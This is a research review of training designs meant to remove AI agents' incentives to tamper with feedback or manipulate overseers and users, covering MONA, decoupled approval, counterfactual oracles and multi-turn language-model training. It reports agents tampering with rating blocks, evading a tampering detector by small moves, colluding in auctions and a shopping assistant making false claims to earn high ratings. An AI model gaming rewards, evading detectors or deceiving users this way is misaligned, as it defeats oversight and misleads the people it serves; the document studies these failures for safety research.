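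The best agent's average score by the designers' standard was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 an agent would get by wandering around for 50 steps without moving a box into the hole. This also weakens the safety result, because blocking a camera and delivering two boxes is harder than delivering one, and an agent that can rarely deliver one has little opportunity to hack. Heath makes the same point and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour.

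With longer training, the agent might approach 99.9%, or it might find mistakes in the classifiers and begin to hack. Most settings had only one run, so some of the differences between them could also be due to chance. Picking the best of many single runs tends to overstate a method's performance, which makes 11.9% unreliable even as an estimate for agents with this little training. To measure how much learned approval reduces performance, someone would have to train agents with perfect and learned approval for the same number of steps, with several seeds each, until their performance stopped improving.

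### The missing larger tests

Larger experiments with MONA are hard to find. The original study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, and Heath's small extension seems to be the main published follow-up. Neither includes a task in which real outcomes could teach an agent something useful that the overseer didn't know, so we still have no measurement of the loss that worried Ngo most.

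Lindner told Filan that the original team began with much more complex coding tasks and with several agents working together, but the language models of the time rarely explored sensible strategies, so RL had little to reinforce. He attributed this to the general state of RL training and expected such experiments to have become much easier by mid-2025. He also accepted that nobody trying to improve a coding agent would build it as his team had. He would rather start with a task for which people want the best possible agent and work out how to supply approval for that task.

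In one abandoned experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had its own price limit and earned the difference between that limit and the price it paid. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to teach them to bid up to their limits. The ordinary RL agents explored ways to collude and briefly earned more by doing so, but then went back to bidding up to their limits. Because there was no lasting hack to prevent, the experiment couldn't show any benefit from MONA. The researchers blamed the longer episodes and the difficulty of training two agents at once.

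*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed language models in simple grid environments built for safety research. Leading models earned high observed rewards while neglecting hidden safety goals, even though they had not been trained on those tasks. The researchers concluded that standard changes to exploration and credit assignment may not be enough to stop such failures. They did not test MONA, but MONA is partly a change to credit assignment, and it removes only the incentive that its own training would have created. It therefore may not stop failures that models already show before that training, and larger tests should examine this possible limit.

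A model could therefore have already learned to hack in earlier training. MONA removed this kind of learned hacking in Camera Dropbox, where approval came from a policy that never hacked. Farquhar and colleagues did not repeat that test with a language model. A language model's overseer might not recognise the hacking and might keep approving the steps that lead to it.

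## What decoupled, counterfactual and current-reward feedback cost

Under MONA, an agent can still gain from influence in one way, by misleading the overseer about its current action. Decoupled approval weakens this remaining incentive. Counterfactual and current-reward objectives don't need a rating for every action, but the developer has to supply something else, such as answers that nobody reads or a good model of the user. Experiments on these designs are small and measure some of the drawbacks much better than others.

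### How inflated ratings cancel out

Uesato and colleagues built decoupling into a policy gradient algorithm. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a and a query k separately from its policy π.
3. It carries out a and asks for a rating of k.
4. It receives a rating d, which tampering may have changed.
5. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights θ using the query alone:

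θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make k more likely. A high rating therefore makes k more likely. If k were always the same as a, this would be an ordinary policy gradient trained on approval.

Suppose the overseer's true rating of the query is δ, and tampering adds c to whatever rating is in progress, so that d = δ + c. The average adjustment, leaving out α, is then

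average of δ · ∇ log π(k | s) + (average of c) × (average of ∇ log π(k | s))

The second term splits into two averages only because the agent draws k independently of a, so the action can change c but carries no information about k. The last average is always zero, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, and making one more likely makes the others less likely by the same total. The second term is therefore zero, and the average adjustment is the same as it would be without tampering.

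To see this with numbers, take an agent that works with probability 0.75 and tampers with probability 0.25. The overseer's true ratings are 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to the rating in progress. If the policy has a single weight, each rating point for working moves it 0.25 towards work, and each point for tampering moves it 0.75 the other way. Without decoupling, the average movement is

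0.75 × 1 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 10 × 0.75 = −1.69

so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, tampering raises every rating by 2.5 on average, whatever the query. That adds 0.75 × 2.5 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 0.75 = 0, which leaves only the 0.19 that comes from the true ratings, and the agent learns to work.

The cancellation holds only on average. If this agent happens to tamper while asking for a rating of tampering, the weight moves 7.5 in the wrong direction, which is 40 times as far as it moves in the right direction on average. Under decoupling, tampering therefore still adds noise, and the algorithm needs more ratings to average it out.

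Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action, needs a further correction. When the agent favours tampering during training, it both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so the inflated ratings fall mostly on tampering queries. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for queries the agent was less likely to ask. They ran each algorithm 100 times on a problem with two actions. Q-learning favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the correction and 15% without it, while approval without decoupling never did.

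### What the agents lost in REALab

The main experiments took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent reads its feedback from physical objects. Each rating is represented by the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and standing on a sensor opens the way to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

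Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They also recorded the true return, which measures how well the agent did the task. For comparison, they trained an agent that received true rewards directly and so had no reason to touch the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
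| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning, not decoupled | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference with untamperable rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval's return here is more than ten times that of ordinary RL. The reference is a harder test because it shows the return an agent could get if its feedback were secure. The decoupled policy gradient falls short of the reference's 14.8 points by 1.1, or about 7%, and decoupled Q-learning falls short by 2.9, or about 20%.

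Decoupling itself doesn't seem to cause these losses. Both algorithms did at least as well with it as without it, and approval Q-learning without decoupling fell 36% short of the reference. The policy gradient's gain of 0.3 from decoupling could be chance, since returns varied by up to a point between runs. Part of the 7% loss may come from using policy gradient, because the reference was based on Q-learning.

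Most of the reduction in tampering came from myopic approval. Replacing ordinary RL with an undecoupled approval policy gradient cut tampering from 78% to 18% of episodes, and decoupling then cut it to 6%. The undecoupled Q-learning agent collected apples as intended until it came across the blocks. It then threw one to raise its rating and went back to collecting apples. This matches Ngo's description of myopic agents, which exploit chances to tamper but don't seek them out. How much decoupling adds therefore depends on how often the agent comes across such chances in the ordinary course of its task.

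The tampering detector did badly for a reason also seen in the loan experiment. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on an agent it had not been trained on, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained with the detector's penalties learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, agents collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The decoupled policy gradient earned 13.7, the undecoupled one 14.4 and the reference 14.1, and all three tampered in 1% of episodes. In this task the approval discouraged tampering, which made decoupling less necessary. In a broader test on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, the decoupled policy gradient reached at least 80% of the approver's true return on all of them, while the undecoupled one did so on only 35%.

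### What the REALab figures leave out

The approval in these experiments came from the reference agent's own value estimates, which it had learned from true rewards. The overseer therefore had excellent foresight, because it had learned from outcomes through a channel nobody could corrupt. A developer with such a channel wouldn't need decoupled approval. The 7% and 20% losses show how well agents learn from very good approval, but they exclude the losses from an overseer's poor predictions, which Ngo's objection centred on.

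Even good approval can mislead an agent that makes mistakes. The approver rated each action as if the agent would play perfectly afterwards, so it might have approved a shortcut along a cliff edge even if the agent was clumsy enough to fall. Uesato and colleagues say approval should ideally reflect what the agent will actually do next. An overseer would then have to keep revising their ratings as the agent improved, which they may find unnatural.

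Each result is an average of only two training runs (three for ordinary RL), and the figures also exclude the cost of human feedback. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps. Rating one query per step, at one second each, would take a person almost 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. But many of the agents stopped improving much earlier, and a company would probably train a model to supply most of the ratings. Uesato and colleagues also point to approval-based methods that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple levels in Minecraft from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. These estimates are too far apart for a developer to set a budget from the REALab results.

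Decoupling keeps the number of ratings at one per step, but the overseer may have to rate an action whose results they never see. Uesato and colleagues expect people to find this easier if the actions are large and meaningful. A robot's proposed destination, for example, is easier to judge than a motor command.

Finally, the proof assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally. That assumption fails for actions that Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising, which raise the rating of queries about that action. An assistant might send its user an article praising assistants that send articles. Decoupling still makes the extra reward rarer. If the assistant sends the article 1% of the time, an undecoupled agent gets the bonus on one step in 100. A decoupled agent gets it only when it sends the article and asks about sending it on the same step, which happens once in 10,000. This protection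 shrinks as the action becomes more common, so it works best if training starts with an agent that rarely tampers. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something similar protected their agents in REALab, where the assumption did not strictly hold either.

### Oracles that learn only from unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply a similar separation to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts can gain by choosing forecasts that make themselves come true. For example, a prediction that a company will do well may attract investors who make it do well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future dangers want the opposite, a warning that turns out false because they acted on it.

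Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle trains only on answers that nobody reads. After each answer, a random process occasionally hides it. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. If F is the quantity to predict and o is the answer, the reward is

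R = I · S(F, o), with for example S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise. The squared penalty makes the average of F the best answer, so the oracle does best by giving the average value that F would have if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the safety of this design in causal terms. The state of the actual world, where people read and react, has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

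Most of the oracle's answers are useless for training, because it learns only from the hidden ones. If a share e is hidden, n training signals require n/e questions. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% are hidden. Then 10,000 training signals take a million questions, or almost three years at 1,000 questions a day. Hiding 10% would cut this to 100,000 questions, but one user in ten would get no answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the oracle to answer questions in batches that are hidden or shown as a whole, but this doesn't change the share of answers it learns from.

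A developer could instead hide every answer for a time before releasing the oracle. The oracle would learn from every question, but nobody would benefit from its answers until its release. Forecasts about next year would still take a year to score.

Users also have to avoid replacing a hidden answer with one from another oracle. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first may predict the world in which they read the second one's reply, which brings back the influence that the design was supposed to remove. People would therefore sometimes have to go without advice, even on urgent matters.

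The automatic scoring limits what people can ask. Questions about stock prices or next month's sales are easy to score, but nobody can write an automatic test for whether a user should change careers. To find out whether a medical treatment will work, people must be ready to test it whenever the process hides the answer. The scoring system must also be secure, since an oracle that could manipulate it would have an incentive to do so.

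### Forecasts that change the result

An experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows a loss of accuracy that more data can't remove. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the forecast, a company earned its basic profit p. If people did read it, the company earned 70% of p plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a basic profit of 6 and a forecast of 6 thus earned

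0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

During training, the oracle's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on forecasts that people read. It correctly predicted that the profit would be 6 without its forecast, but the profit was 7.8 when people read the forecast.

An oracle trained on the forecasts that people read would learn to give a forecast that makes itself true. For this company that forecast is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Its error would be zero, but it would also raise the company's profit by 4.5 above the level without a forecast, which nobody asked the oracle to do.

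The counterfactual oracle's error hurts some readers but not others. An investor who needs to know next year's actual profit gets a forecast that is wrong by 1.8, while a regulator who wants to know how healthy the company is without publicity gets exactly the right answer. The design works best for forecasts that have little effect on what they predict, but those forecasts also give an oracle the least opportunity for influence.

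Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of safe answers, so its answers don't have to be hidden. It learns from every question, and people can judge the results by any standard they like. For example, they could fund both the research project it recommends and a randomly chosen one, then reward it according to how much better its choice turned out. This comparison requires funding a second project, and the oracle can't give any answer that isn't on the list. It can still make a listed answer come true by giving it.

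*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version of the oracle that withholds answers only inside its planning model. Users receive every real answer, so none has to be withheld to collect data, but the oracle needs a model that can predict what would happen if users didn't receive an answer.

### Modelling a person without the system's influence

Path-specific objectives require similar modelling, because the designer must estimate how the delicate state, such as a user's political beliefs, would have developed under a default action. In their paper on these objectives, Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't generally measure the required effect once it extends beyond a single step.

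To see why, suppose a video company wants to know how much extra viewing a political series would bring if the series left viewers' beliefs unchanged. The company can compare people who were shown the series with people who weren't, but no experiment can produce viewers who have seen it and still hold the beliefs of people who haven't. A simulator can model such viewers, provided its assumptions about cause and effect are right.

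The agent can still observe and respond to the delicate state even when its score uses a replacement for that state. In the example of the ice cream and the blocked path, an agent that finds the person already in the river takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. It then took the open path, which raised its average recorded return from 1 to 1.43. Under a score that also penalised the push, its average fell from 1 to 0.9. Because the agent can adapt to changes it didn't seek, it loses less than one that must ignore the person entirely.

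Another test of the method used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A group of small neural networks learned to predict which articles users would click on. Users became more loyal when they got good recommendations, and more interested in whatever topics the networks showed them. At regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. This selection favoured networks whose users had become more predictable, so it created an incentive to change users' tastes.

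The researchers removed the incentive by calculating the score used for selection as if users' tastes had stayed the same, had developed under random recommendations, or had followed a simple rule. Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in tastes by similar amounts without a meaningful loss of accuracy. They added less than 15% to training time. The networks could still build loyalty, which the researchers had not treated as delicate.

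This is the most encouraging estimate here of the overhead of a counterfactual objective, but the researchers knew every simulated user's tastes exactly and had written the rule by which those tastes changed. A real company would have to infer both from behaviour that its own recommendations had already shaped, which is the hardest part. The 15% covers only the extra computation, not the work of building a model of users' tastes and how they change.

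The benefit was also limited, because people's tastes kept drifting. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing people more of the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues present this drift as an example of the accidental effects their method doesn't prevent, and they know of no general way to prove such effects harmless.

### Planning with today's reward function

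Current-reward optimisation doesn't need to estimate how a person would have developed, because it scores every predicted future by the current reward function. But the agent does have to predict those futures. Uesato and colleagues describe an implementation that learns one model of how the world responds to actions and another of the reward, then trains the policy entirely inside these models, so the policy can't tamper with anything outside them during training.

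A current-reward agent's plans can only be as good as its world model, and training tends to favor plans that the model overrates. Suppose ten plans are available. Nine are worth 10 points each, and the model values them correctly. The tenth is worth 6, but the model values it at 11, so the agent chooses it and loses 4 points. The more plans the agent searches, the more likely it is to find one that the model overrates. An ordinary RL agent would try the plan, receive 6 points and lower its estimate. A current-reward agent can also update its world model from experience, but it acts on the error until it does.

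Everitt and colleagues identify another loss in the safer version of the design, which plans as if its current reward function will never change and so can't prepare for corrections. In their grid world, the agent might carry rocks to the goal until the user corrects its reward, and then have to remove them to make room for diamonds. If it spends 20 steps bringing rocks and 20 removing them, it wastes 40 steps. In return, the user can correct the agent at any time without resistance.

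An agent that expected the correction could go straight for the diamonds. Everitt and colleagues suggest that it could work out what its reward function would have become under a fixed, safe policy, then optimise that function. In the example, the safe policy is to go to the user and wait, so the agent can predict the correction and act on it from the start. But the agent needs a causal model of how users give corrections, it can require a lot of computation, and it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. It also has an incentive to learn more about its goal, which might extend to interrogating the user. To limit these risks, Everitt and colleagues propose letting the user switch the agent back to the simpler design at any time.

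Neither version protects the information that the reward function receives. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver and uses it to make it look as if the car has arrived. Scoring by the current reward function doesn't help, because that function hasn't changed. One remedy is to reward the car according to its internal estimate of where it is, which draws on everything it has observed. The designers must then interpret that estimate correctly, which adds to the modelling work. These claims concern ideal agents in causal diagrams, so we can't use them to calculate a percentage loss to compare with those from REALab.

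### When present preferences are a poor guide

Even with a perfect world model, a current-reward agent can serve a person badly if their preferences change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) show this with small constructed examples, which prove that such failures are possible but don't measure how common they are.

In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, and by his initial preferences it should do so and keep encouraging him. But once Derek is a poet he hates it, and by his new preferences each further step is worth −10. After 100 steps he has lost 1,000 points, yet the assistant still scores the plan as a success. Since nothing limits the number of steps or the size of the penalty, judging by initial preferences can be arbitrarily bad for the person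 Derek becomes.

The example also shows that an agent can have a reason to change someone's preferences even if it gains nothing from the new ones. The assistant gets reward for making Derek a poet, and being a poet makes him dislike poetry, but the dislike itself earns the assistant no reward.

One remedy is to measure Derek's preferences again. If he can give up poetry, an assistant that checks with him each month will soon help him do so. But this depends on how free people are to change their minds between measurements, and Carroll and colleagues point out that regular measurement may fail once an agent has locked a preference in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first records his preferences, it will keep him one. If he loses interest, it will win him back, and whenever anyone asks, he'll say he wants more.

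Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings. One option is to score the system by the preferences people would have developed without it, as path-specific objectives do when preferences are the delicate state. This avoids some lock-in, but it doesn't reward the system for helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, and it doesn't protect Derek if he would have wanted to be a poet anyway. A stricter rule forbids the system from changing how a person's preferences develop at all, but in most of their examples the only policy this allows is to do nothing.

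They also propose a rule that permits influence if everyone the person might become would accept it. For every set of preferences θ that the person could come to have, the policy π must satisfy

expected value of π, judged by θ ≥ expected value of doing nothing, judged by θ

Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some θ without being worse for another. A policy fails if it scores below doing nothing under any one possible set of preferences. For example, a pupil who dislikes algebra might score a course of lessons at −1 now but would score it at +5 after taking it. Doing nothing scores 0 both times, so the tutor may not teach, because the pupil's present score is below 0.

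This is a loss of legitimate influence, and it matters most in education and therapy. A current-reward tutor would also refuse to teach this pupil, unless the pupil already wanted something that algebra helps to achieve, such as passing an exam. The designer could decide that the pupil's later judgement should count, but would have to explain why the pupil's later approval is legitimate and Bob's is not. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle this, though they observe that people often help one another acceptably without one.

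### Which cost a developer can best afford

Which design is least burdensome depends on what a developer already has. A forecasting service with many quickly settled questions can hide some answers without losing much, while a robotics company with an accurate simulator is better suited to using current rewards. Where experts already review proposed actions, decoupled approval may add little work. A tutoring company needs to check the last column most carefully, because a design with modest technical drawbacks may still remove the AI's incentive to teach.

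| Design | Data | Foresight | Modelling | Legitimate influence it may forgo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | High: a rating for each training step, often of an action not taken | High: the overseer must judge long-run value in advance | Low, unless a model supplies the ratings | Benefits that the overseer doesn't foresee |
| Counterfactual oracle | Very high: only hidden answers count | Low: events decide the score | Low, but needs a secure automatic check | Forecasts that usefully change what they predict |
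| Path-specific objective | Moderate: enough to estimate the delicate state | Low for the overseer | High: must simulate people without the system's influence | Any benefit that comes through the delicate state |
| Current-reward optimisation | Moderate: enough to learn the reward and keep it up to date | Low for the overseer, because the model makes the predictions | High: must predict the results of long plans | Changes that the person doesn't yet value |

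## How much long-horizon training gains in language models

Language models allow a more direct comparison of short and long horizons than grid worlds do, because developers have trained them both ways. Developers first trained chatbots on ratings of single replies, which is close to myopic optimisation, and have since moved towards rewards for whole conversations and completed tasks. Models trained over longer horizons usually score higher in published comparisons, but most of these scores depend on how pleased a judge or user is, and a chatbot can raise them by influencing that judge or user.

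### Rating one reply at a time

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same conversation. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) explains that, for longer conversations, developers commonly treat everything up to the user's latest message as one long prompt and train only the final reply. Each reply is then a complete episode with one action and one reward. Standard preference datasets also encourage this approach because, according to *MUSIC* (2025), they typically compare conversations that differ only in the last turn.

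Training a language model with a discount factor of 1 can still be myopic, because if the episode ends with the reply, the discount applies only to the tokens inside it. The first word then gets as much credit for the rating as the last, and no word gets credit for what the user does next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor to 1. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues likewise treat a whole reply as one step, because they end a step when the agent receives a reward or a response it could take into account.

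Popular chatbots trained this way provide only limited evidence that near-myopic training can compete, because their makers were mostly competing with companies that used the same method. The chatbots had also learned many of their abilities by predicting text, before anyone rated a reply.

Single-reply training rewards a chatbot for its immediate reply, which gives it little incentive to ask what the user wants, as Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM*. The chatbot tends to guess, and the user has to correct it. A rater who thought about the rest of the conversation might reward a question, as a MONA overseer should. But Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that raters find it very hard to tell whether a question is better than a direct answer until they see how the user responds and what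 the chatbot does with the response. Ngo made the same argument about the email.

### Rewards for finished tasks

The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes how researchers extended RL from single replies to entire conversations. In *MICA* (2026), for example, a chatbot for emotional support learns from a return that includes rewards from later turns. The chatbot therefore gets credit for helping someone feel better over several turns, but it would also get credit for making them easier to please.

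Agents that use tools often have an even simpler reward. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent repeatedly produces an output, such as a search, and receives the result. It gets a single reward, only when the task ends.

Making such an agent myopic hinders training much more than keeping a chatbot myopic does. Suppose a task takes 40 turns and only the last one earns a reward. If γ is 0, the first 39 turns have a return of 0, so the agent learns nothing about them unless someone supplies approval for each one. If γ is 0.95, the first turn is still credited with about 14% of the final reward, which weakens the incentive for early influence without removing it.

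A discount also teaches the agent to finish quickly, which is useful if it was wasting time but harmful if it should have checked its work. *ProCredit* (2026) shows that adding a turn that achieves nothing lowers the return of every earlier turn by 1 − γ times the discounted rewards still to come. If γ is 0.95 and those discounted rewards total 1, the extra turn lowers the return by 0.05.

### Single-turn and multi-turn training compared

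Lang and colleagues tested their argument by training two T5 language models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to teach a topic to another model playing a student. Students preferred different ways of learning, and the teacher didn't know each student's preference in advance.

The single-turn teacher learned from comparisons between two replies. A language model rated each reply by its likely effect on the whole conversation. Two versions of the multi-turn teacher learned from comparisons between complete conversations. One used RLHF, which turns preferences into a reward, and the other, MTPO-τ, used the preferences directly. Google's Gemini Ultra then judged the resulting conversations.

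| Multi-turn method | Preferred to single-turn RLHF, 770 million parameters | Preferred to single-turn RLHF, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ | 72.3% | 95.1% |

The single-turn ratings resemble non-myopic approval, so this experiment comes closer than the MONA tests to measuring the loss that worried Ngo. With the smaller model and the same kind of reward, the single-turn teacher did almost as well as the multi-turn one, but with the larger model it did much worse. Gemini Ultra still rated it better than a teacher trained only to imitate example conversations in 79% of comparisons for the smaller model and 71% for the larger.

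Lang and colleagues also tried a second single-turn teacher, whose rater saw the rest of the conversation after each of the two replies. A weaker judge preferred this teacher to the first one only 48.5% of the time, so seeing how the conversations turned out brought no improvement. The judge preferred multi-turn RLHF to both, 59% and 60% of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates of a reply's value go out of date as the teacher changes during training. If so, an overseer who kept rating new replies might close part of the gap with multi-turn RLHF, but would have to give more feedback.

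The scores don't measure how much the student learned. The judge's instructions describe good teaching as clear and enthusiastic presentation, active participation and a student who feels comfortable asking questions, so a teacher could earn a higher score by making lessons look livelier. Lang and colleagues also trained a simulated car dealer whose reward was the sale price. They explain the value of long-term planning with a similar example, in which a seller's high opening price looks bad at first but later helps to raise the final price. The customer then pays more, even though the gain in performance looks legitimate.

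*CollabLLM* aims at gains that users would more clearly welcome. Wu and colleagues scored each reply by simulating the next few turns with another language model as the user:

reward for a reply = average score of the conversations that follow it

Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, was trained to help with writing, coding and maths. Its score combined task success, a length penalty and a rating of how engaging the conversation was.

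On average, the trained model did 18.5% better at the tasks than the best alternative and scored 46.3% higher for interactivity. These figures don't measure the effect of a longer horizon, because the alternatives were the original model and the same model with a prompt telling it to ask questions. The task gains are also relative, so in maths, for instance, accuracy rose from 12.5% with the prompt to 16.5% after training. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%, but this study also didn't include a model trained on single replies.

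In a smaller test on document editing, Wu and colleagues compared horizons by training one version on the same kind of score without any simulated future, and others with one, two or three simulated future turns. The versions trained with future turns wrote documents closer to the target, used fewer tokens and were more interactive. Two turns balanced these gains well against the extra computation, which suggests that a developer can get much of the benefit without optimising over a whole conversation.

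A coding example in *CollabLLM* shows where the benefit comes from. A user asks for a program that splits a text file into words but leaves out several details. One reply guesses the details and gets the program wrong, while another asks about them first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the guess, but scoring the replies by simulating the rest of the conversation strongly favoured asking. An overseer told to consider the rest of the conversation might well have approved of asking too. *CollabLLM* doesn't include a comparison with such an overseer, so we can't tell how much of the gain requires simulated outcomes.

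The habit of asking also made the trained model less likely to answer clear questions directly. On a separate set of questions, it correctly asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but correctly gave a direct answer to only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%.

Some improvements in conversation come from better training data. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) added as few as 10,000 multi-turn conversations to the later training of Olmo 3, an open language model, and its score on their conversation test improved by up to 12%. *ICPO* (2026) teaches models to respond to unclear instructions with less confidence, and reports an average gain of 75% over standard RL. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses answers to a complete question as the standard for rewarding a model that receives the question in pieces. Comparing an old single-turn chatbot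 with a new multi-turn one could therefore overstate the gains from the longer horizon.

A longer horizon also doesn't fix a faulty reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a chatbot on conversations with a simulated user, using the average score of its replies as the reward. The chatbot exploited many of the same weaknesses in the reward as one trained on single replies, for example by asking several questions at once.

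### Rewards for each step don't imply a short horizon

A developer chooses separately how often the agent receives a reward and how far back the training algorithm passes credit. People often confuse the two by treating step-by-step feedback as a form of myopia.

| | Each action gets credit only for its own reward | Each action gets credit for the rest of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step | Single-reply RLHF and MONA | Ordinary RL with step-by-step feedback |
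| Reward only at the end | The agent learns nothing about earlier steps | Agents trained on finished tasks |

The ordinary RL agents in the MONA experiments belong in the upper right, and they learned multi-step hacks even though they received a reward at each step. More frequent feedback makes the agent's work easier to judge but doesn't by itself remove the influence incentive.

Much of the research on step-by-step feedback uses math problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, who also led the work on decoupled approval, and others at DeepMind compared rewarding correct steps with rewarding correct final answers. Rewarding final answers produced about as many correct answers and needed fewer human labels. But getting sound reasoning behind those answers required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it.

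In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger advantage on harder problems. A reward model trained on individual steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, against 72.4% for one trained on final answers. However, the researchers used both models only to choose among finished solutions and did not train the model that wrote the solutions with them. The result therefore concerns the quality of the reward models, not the optimisation horizon.

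In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released results for its reasoning model, R1, that strongly supported rewarding outcomes. An early version learned from rewards for correct final answers and proper formatting, and its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up, partly because steps were hard to define and partly because the model could exploit the reward.

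This isn't evidence against myopia as the MONA paper defines it. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens and then answers has taken only one step, because nothing outside it responds along the way. A developer could therefore train a model to reason at length on verified answers and still give it no credit for anything that happens after the answer. The model could still mislead its judge within that step, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that very long or consequential steps are hard to evaluate. The risk is smaller in mathematics, because a program can check the answer.

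For agents that take many actions, newer methods combine rewards for individual steps with a reward for the final outcome. *TRACE* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on difficult search tasks. The agent was rewarded for its final answer and for each search whose results made the correct answer easier for a second model to predict. It began to improve earlier than an agent trained only on final answers. *TRACE* suggests this is because training on outcomes alone penalises useful early searches whenever the agent makes a mistake later.

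This fits Shah's guess that feedback on each step would help current models. It supports MONA less strongly, because *TRACE* keeps the reward for the final answer and gives credit to a search after seeing what it found. MONA doesn't allow this, and Farquhar and colleagues note that the restriction rules out several ways of generating step-by-step feedback automatically. Without them, the developer has to pay for more judgement from people or models.

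### Satisfaction before and after the facts

Higher ratings may also mean that users have formed a false impression. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured this with a shopping assistant. A customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant could see each product's details, but the customer could learn them only by asking.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from hindsight ratings, given after the rater had seen a simulation of what happened next, including whether the purchase met the customer's needs. Language models played the customer and the rater in training. The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people.

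| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if they bought something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying 200 dollars when the cheapest cost 150 gave a utility of 0.75. People who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings therefore did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

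In this case, the safer hindsight objective lowered immediate ratings, the company's own measure, by only 0.05 points, a difference small enough to be chance. It raised customers' true utility by 0.59. The other assistant's apparent success depended on customers not yet knowing what they had bought.

The result counts against simple myopia, because the assistant trained on immediate ratings did worse. It had learned to make false claims within a single conversation, which a short horizon doesn't prevent. Hindsight can bring back the incentive to manipulate the overseer, as can the semi-myopia that Ngo and Shah discussed. Liang and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping the conversation out of the model that simulates the result, so the assistant can't make a bad television look good by praising it.

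This protection covers beliefs about products better than preferences. If an assistant persuaded someone that they needed an expensive television, they might still be happy with it in hindsight. The experiment could not test this, because the researchers told each person what to look for. It also didn't include an informed reviewer who checked the assistant's claims against the product details. Such a reviewer would have spotted a false claim about 8K resolution without any simulation.

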